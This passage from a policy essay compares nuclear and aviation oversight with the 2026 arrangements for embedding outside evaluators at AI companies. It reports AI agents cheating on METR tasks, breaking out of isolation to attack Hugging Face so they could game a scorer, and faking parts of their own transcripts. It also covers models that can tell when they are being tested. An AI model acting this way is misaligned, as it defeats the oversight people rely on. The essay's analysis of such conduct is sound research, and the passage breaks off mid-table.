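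This pressure sometimes needed help from the regulator. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the chief executives of other companies had a strong interest in fixing it, but its owner did not make the necessary changes until the government intervened. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the plant to close. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the chairman and the president both left in 1988.

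INPO is an unusual outside check because the nuclear industry controls it. No single company does, but its board consists entirely of nuclear executives. INPO leaves lobbying to other organizations, although industry control could have made it a lobbying group itself. It says it is legally barred from promoting nuclear power.

The oil industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote safety standards and also lobbied against regulation. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the institute resisted a federal rule that would have required drilling companies to have a complete safety management system. The government announced that rule only after the 2010 blowout, almost two decades after Britain had adopted a similar approach. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but can't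 replace it.

### How much credit peer review deserves

American nuclear plants improved a great deal after INPO was founded. INPO's chief executive told the commission in 2010 that the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. A typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010.

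These figures came from the head of the organization claiming part of the credit, and output mainly measures reliability. More importantly, there was no comparison group, because INPO inspected every commercial reactor in the country. Over the same years, the NRC added resident inspectors, tightened its rules and demanded better training. Owners also had commercial reasons to improve. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that electricity deregulation and the sale of plants to specialized companies had raised reactors' output by about 10%.

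Peer review probably contributed something the NRC could not, because a regulator mainly enforces minimum standards, while INPO asks good plants to get better. But nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without peer review.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that peer pressure alone may not be enough. Chemical companies created a voluntary safety program, Responsible Care, after the 1984 leak in Bhopal, India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied its American members in 2000 and found no sign that they were reducing pollution faster than companies outside the program. At that time the program had no outside inspections and rarely punished members.

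### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurized water. Nuclear engineer and industry critic Lochbaum (2017) wrote that a break in the lining could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island.

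According to Lochbaum, the plant's managers had repeatedly blocked cleaning and inspection of the lid because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the NRC's resident inspectors had known of signs of leaking acid and corrosion, but had not recognized how serious they were or fully passed them on. People had got used to a warning sign, as they had at NASA before the Challenger disaster.

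In August 2001, NRC headquarters asked plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracked nozzles by the end of the year. The plant's owner wanted to wait for its next refueling, and the NRC let it run the reactor until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made this decision in large part to spare the company money.

INPO's teams would have visited several times while the acid was causing corrosion, and they did not stop it either. Because the grades are secret, outsiders can't check how INPO rated the plant. In 2004, INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, partly in response to Davis-Besse.

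The plant had resident inspectors, visiting inspectors and peer reviewers, and all of them missed the hole. To find it, someone had to look at the lid, and the managers controlled when that happened. Several outside checks help less than they seem to if they all rely on the same managers for information.

### Accident investigators who can't punish anyone

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 because an investigator may have to blame the regulator. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. In November 1975 the NTSB reported that the FAA had known for years that pilots and controllers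 misunderstood each other's terms, and had not fixed the problem.

The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence but can only recommend changes. The Transportation Department must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days. The board's conclusions can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over the report's wording, though they still face lawsuits based on the underlying facts.

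The NTSB has a small staff, so it relies on the companies involved. It can invite the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to become "parties" to an investigation and lend it their experts. The FAA takes part by right. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they need the NTSB's permission to release information. They help gather facts and can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's own staff write the analysis and its board members decide the cause.

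The investigation of USAir Flight 427 shows why the NTSB needs manufacturers' help but can't let them decide the cause of a crash. The Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing 132 people. A Boeing engineer studying data from a test of the valve that moved the rudder noticed that a jam could make the rudder swing the wrong way. An outsider might easily have missed this. Boeing still argued that there was not enough evidence to blame the rudder and that the pilots might have caused the crash. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that the rudder had most likely reversed, and Boeing later redesigned the system.

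The RAND Corporation criticized the party system around 2000, in a study that the NTSB had commissioned. It warned that parties who expected to be sued had a conflict of interest, and recommended that the NTSB use more independent experts. The NTSB can punish a party that breaks its rules. In June 2024 Boeing discussed details of an investigation with reporters; the NTSB was investigating how a panel had blown out of a Boeing aircraft in flight. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering, but let the company remain a party.

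According to the oil spill commission, major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were operating at least ten times as many flights. Investigators deserve only part of the credit, because jet engines, radar and better training also helped. Investigators had two advantages in winning companies' cooperation. First, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, so airlines and manufacturers badly needed the public to believe that somebody would find the cause of each crash. Second, companies that stayed out of an investigation would have no part in explaining their own product.

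### Reports that can't be used against the person who makes them

Six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1975 the FAA set up a national program for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to run the program. NASA had expertise in aviation and no power to punish pilots.

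NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others use it to report what went wrong. NASA's analysts read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove anything that could identify the reporter. They alert the FAA and others to urgent dangers and put many of the reports in a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

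The FAA also promises not to fine a pilot or suspend her license for breaking a rule if she reported the event within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no violation in the previous five years. It may still record the violation, and the promise does not cover accidents or crimes, such as flying drunk. Pilots therefore have a good reason to report honest mistakes.

These reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone, but they can't show how common it is, because some people report every mistake and others report none. A rise in reports may only mean that more pilots have heard of the program.

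The NRC is now trying a similar incentive with companies. Morgan Lewis reports that a problem of low to moderate significance will no longer count against a plant's rating if the company finds it first, though inspectors will still check the repair. That should encourage companies to look for problems, but it makes the rating less informative to outsiders.

### What AI companies have and lack

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. After the Hugging Face incident, several chief executives said they supported letting evaluators work inside their companies. But an AI developer can also gain customers from a rival's failure. American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies in 1979, so an accident at one did not send its customers to the others.

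Competition also makes it harder for AI companies to copy INPO's peer review teams. A nuclear engineer could show visitors how her plant trained operators without losing any business, whereas an AI developer would be reckless to let a competitor's engineers study how it trains models. Peer reviewers might still examine less sensitive matters, such as how companies respond to incidents, but independent evaluators would have to do most of the reviewing.

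The most obvious thing AI developers lack is a strong regulator. No American agency licenses frontier models, so nobody could shut a developer down the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom. Insurers may not fill the gap either. They have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests. If the exclusions are allowed, insurers that use them will have no reason to charge more for the risks they no longer cover.

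Nuclear technology also changes slowly. A resident inspector can spend years learning how one reactor behaves, and most of what she learns remains true. An evaluator at an AI company might see several new models in a year. Charnock and colleagues argue that this favors a continuous presence, because findings from a periodic visit soon go out of date. To keep embedded evaluators independent, they suggest that colleagues who don't work at the developer regularly review the findings. What happened at Davis-Besse is a reason to give those colleagues the raw records as well.

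Airliners must carry flight recorders built to survive a crash, but no federal law requires AI developers to keep a comparable record of what their agents do. The developer usually holds the only logs, so an accident investigator without legal powers would see only what the developer agrees to share.

Confidential reporting may be the easiest of these arrangements to adapt, since it needs no access to a company's systems and AI developers already have plenty of near misses. But the FAA's form of immunity would do little for AI engineers, who have no license to lose. They are more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so an AI reporting system would have to protect them from their employers.

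## On what terms AI companies admit outside evaluators

No American agency stations inspectors at AI developers, so an evaluator who wants access has to agree on terms with the developer. For several years those terms usually covered a short test of a new model just before its release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few evaluators company computers and access to internal records. Both companies still choose whom to admit, and they have offered some evaluators much better terms than others.

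### Short tests before release

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude with their developers' cooperation in early 2023. The next joint evaluation with a developer that METR lists in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* came in August 2024. During that gap, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, published the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024). He wrote that many people in AI safety thought METR regularly tested models before release, but that it seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023.

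His complaint soon went out of date. Between August 2024 and November 2025, METR published nine reports on models it had tested in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given outsiders both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. In its answers, in the nonprofit's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of capabilities including deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work.

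Evaluators got more tests but not much more time. OpenAI and SecureBio agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to evaluate Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but ended up with four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

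Developers also keep adjusting a model's safeguards until launch, so an evaluator may not get to test the version that customers will use. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

### What these tests can't show

More time would not solve every problem with black-box access. Some models can now tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that a model that can do this and also deceive could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do much the same, but a model might learn to do it in training without its developer's knowledge.

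An evaluator with deeper access can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, using methods that an ordinary customer's account doesn't allow. She can read the model's chain of thought for signs that it has noticed the test. She can compare checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training, to see when a behavior first appeared. She can also search the logs of the model's work for the company's own staff, when it had less reason to expect a test.

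Tests timed to a product launch also come late, because developers use new models internally before selling them, often as agents with access to the company's own code. A model could sabotage the company's work before any outsider had tested it. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking them questions as a user would. Such tests reveal little about an agent that works on its own for hours.

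Researchers disagree about how much evaluations can prove, even with good access. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more when evaluators test groups of agents rather than single models, and called the situation "a mess." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research agreed that results are hard to apply outside the test setting. But he thought there was fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing it to serve some long-term goal.

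METR encountered several of these problems when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR more than black-box access. METR could query the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about the company's practices. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

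The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | About 11 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |

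METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI progress, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

METR was also somewhat reassured by how obvious the bad behavior was. OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggested that the company would notice something worse. But less misbehavior in a future model could mean either that OpenAI has fixed the problem or that the model has learned to hide it. METR wrote that traditional pre-release tests can't rule out the second explanation, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

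### A review that OpenAI had to approve

METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by warning that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

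METR also defended the arrangement. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material, and METR said this check did not lead it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR thought the check was reasonable because developers will share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential. It also saw value in testing how outside evaluation works in practice before anyone negotiated a formal oversight role.

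This is a reasonable defense of one report. But METR's findings were fairly reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to object to them. The review can't show whether OpenAI would have kept to the informal understanding if the findings had been alarming.

### The first evaluators inside

METR began to examine how developers manage risk as well as what their models can do. In October 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging the company's work. Anthropic shared internal documents with METR, answered written questions and let it interview key employees.

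Readers still had to take some of the evidence on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a later Anthropic report, from February 2026, that relied heavily on unpublished material such as a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right not to publish this material.

Four companies took part in a broader exercise in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the raw chain of thought, and information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, once the companies had approved which nonpublic facts it could disclose, a public report. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals that don't depend on product launches.

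The first pilots of embedded assessment were small. METR used a single employee for its three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently tell readers about any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more openness.

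### Promises and bargaining

On September 12, 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day and promised evaluators "employee-like access." Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence."

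Six days after the pledges, evaluators and academics published an open letter on what such arrangements would need to be credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no pay that depends on their findings.
- Each company should admit several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
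- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company could redact only for a limited time and to protect specified interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- The company should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings, and the evaluator's funding should not depend on avoiding them.
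- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Some signatories run evaluation organizations, which would gain work if companies accepted the letter. But some evaluators would lose business under the letter's first condition. It may already exclude Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture also works with Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools.

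In private, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more control than their public statements suggested. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as October 5 both companies had wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

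Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by newer ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot that summer had not followed this practice.

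The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how firmly either company held its opening position. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. On October 14 METR published its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff, quick publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR.

Critics also objected to companies writing these rules at all. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be courting public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

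### What the agreements allow

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters described on October 15. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own task.

| Arrangement | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation; SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
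| Anthropic, second tier | More internal information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Six METR employees with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second tier; Anthropic can't veto findings and may require only narrowly defined redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
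| OpenAI and METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of its monitoring, was still under discussion | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

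(In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, which can include cheating.)

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the closest of these to what Amodei and Altman promised. METR's staff have office space and company computers, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Withholding customer data is in line with the open letter, but withholding the architecture is harder to defend if a risk depends on how the model is built. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, so readers will at least know that there is a dispute.

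SecureBio's terms are much weaker, since it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to form a working relationship. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. That is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic before that decision.

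Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than METR's with Anthropic but unusually specific. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion (covertly working against the developer), that tough tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Because both sides named the claims in advance, readers will be able to see which ones Apollo could not assess.

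OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Apollo may talk only to employees on a list that OpenAI draws up, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

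Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also means an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

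Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

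OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, according to the NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, described the access as "deep" and listed source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things evaluators might see.

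The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, especially since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He also concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the evaluators can interview only approved employees, while OpenAI's own risk assessors presumably don't need permission to talk to a colleague. An evaluator under this restriction is less likely to hear about a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, several sets of inspectors missed a hole in the reactor lid while managers controlled who could look at the lid.

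METR has more freedom at OpenAI in one respect, because it sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying and decides how to search there for bad behavior, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

Goodfire's work looks less like an outside check. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as independent confirmation that they are safe.

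### Who pays, and how many evaluators there are

OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire for their work. It does not pay METR or Transluce, though they may accept credits for computing or for its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work, but has said that funding should eventually come from governments or from a pool, similar to what the Gujarat experiment tried with pollution auditors. METR and other nonprofits in talks with Anthropic planned to use their own money.

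METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also uses the models for its own research and engineering. METR has acknowledged in a report that such benefits encourage it to stay on good terms with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." A company that dislikes an evaluator can choose a different one or go without outside evaluation.

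Outside evaluators are raising more money. METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on work in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. These figures come from CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

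METR has placed six people, more than a tenth of its workforce, at Anthropic, and has also agreed to study OpenAI's largest training run. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If developers bar evaluators from working at two companies at once, METR will need even more researchers. Money alone won't fix the shortage quickly, because AI developers are trying to hire the same specialists.

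### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's early 2026 exercise, and each gave METR access to an internal model and its raw chain of thought. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Google also called for audits of frontier models under government oversight in June 2026. According to the open letter, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, have publicly supported embedding evaluators. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord in September, which includes independent evaluation.

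Supporting the idea of outside evaluation is much easier for a company than negotiating who may read its internal documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have attracted most of the criticism over the terms for outside evaluators, partly because they have announced theirs.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 provides a rough comparison of all five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades are based on the judgment of a small panel of experts.

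Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, also published in December 2025, measures only whether companies disclose specific facts about their models. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and xAI tied for last with a score of 14. OpenAI, for example, received no credit for the item on what it pays for licensed training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Both ratings came out before the embedded assessments of 2026. A company could also score well on the index without letting anyone check whether its disclosures are true.

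### How thorough a check would have to be

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper two levels would need technical methods that don't exist yet.

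SecureBio's four days with Astra would rank near the bottom of this scale. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to the second level, because METR can compare the company's statements with its internal records. But an evaluator working on the company's computers would still struggle to detect records that someone had altered or left out.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a paper led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists what outside scrutiny needs: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Companies have made the most progress on access. A searching attitude, which is easier to overlook, means looking for problems that nobody has specified. METR has some room to do this in OpenAI's training run, while Apollo, with its four agreed claims, has less.

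Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo both include a version of a rule that Charnock and colleagues proposed for embedded assessments. The rule lets a company redact sensitive information but not unfavorable conclusions. It will be hard to apply when the sensitive information is also the evidence for a conclusion. Suppose Apollo found that a particular reward in training had taught a model to deceive its developers. OpenAI could leave the conclusion in the report but redact the description of the reward as a trade secret, and other researchers would have no way to check whether Apollo was right.

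### What follows a bad report

Under the terms that companies and evaluators have described, evaluators who find a problem report it and discuss it with the company, which decides what to do next. After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.

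OpenAI has given its board a way to learn about problems with a model without relying on the managers responsible for it. The board's Safety and Security Committee will have access to the full reports and can speak to the evaluators directly. The open letter had asked for something similar. Directors can overrule executives, but they are also responsible for a company that needs to sell new models.

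The government has so far had more power over launches than outside evaluators have. In the week that METR published its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, several news outlets reported that the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet because of concerns about cyberattacks. OpenAI has also held back the successor to Astra, after the model went beyond the scope of its tasks in the company's own tests. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses safety tests to decide whether a model is ready for release, which could show whether the company gives outsiders' findings as much weight as its own.

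## How attitudes to outsiders affect safety work inside AI companies

A company's attitude to outsiders also affects its own employees. An engineer who helps with an outside investigation needs to know what she may show the investigators, what they will be able to publish, and whether she could lose her job for talking to them. All of these questions came up at OpenAI in 2026, after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's troubles are unusually well documented, partly because it let outsiders publish an account of the attack, so they don't show that it treats outsiders worse than its competitors do.

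### What the investigators could ask

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag," a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation, which produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

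Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the bad behavior.

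METR had published its own proposal for such investigations the day before. The agreement left out three of the proposal's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. The public could therefore learn a great deal about what the agents did in one week, but much less about whether it was likely to happen again.

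The investigators had only two days and OpenAI was still working out what had happened, which were ordinary reasons for a narrow scope. But The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the scope also caused friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the investigators from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had raised concerns that METR wouldn't get enough access.

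### Six days instead of two

When the investigators arrived, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it generated. They asked for more and received about 200 others. They also got 1.2 million entries from an unauthorized message board that the agents had used, but these arrived late on the last day. METR wrote in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

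On August 3 METR sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if METR could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to put together, and invited the investigators back for August 5 and 6.

On the second visit they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three, which suggested that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the visitors had roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected a much fuller set of transcripts and invited them back for August 15 and 16.

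OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The last batch came from a search for any agent that had used the message board, so it was less likely to leave out something nobody had thought to look for. METR estimates that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small experiments. METR would have missed this if it had published after the two days it had planned.

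METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about the test's automated scorer so they could cheat it. Of 100 agents analyzed from the busiest time for joining, 97 gave this as a reason.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

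METR had to rely on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis, and agents running on Sol had taken part in the incident. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They found that it often accepted an agent's own view of events, which may have made some of the behavior look more innocent than it was.

### What the investigators could publish

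OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, and could redact any other nonpublic information. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 passages, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details such as how often the agents' computing environments had reset. METR marked many of the redactions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

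OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and in response METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR wrote in a footnote that during the investigation it was aware it might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this awareness "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction. It added that it stood by its substantive claims.

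Readers can't tell which passages METR would otherwise have written more harshly. METR had a public-spirited reason for restraint, because people would learn less about the next incident if every developer refused to let investigators in. But OpenAI benefits from a softer report whatever METR's motive was.

Paying evaluators from a central pool, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would not remove the pressure to stay on good terms with developers. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it will need a developer's permission to investigate the next incident. American air crash investigators don't need an airline's permission, so they can criticize the airline without worrying that it will shut them out next time.

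### How long the public waited

To judge whether a company was slow to disclose an incident, outsiders need to know when it happened, when the company found out, and when the public did. The table gives these dates for some 2026 incidents. Most of the dates come from the companies' own statements, including those reported by the Associated Press, the Press Trust of India and the Anadolu Agency. The Meta case comes from The Information, a technology news site that had seen an internal report.

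| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
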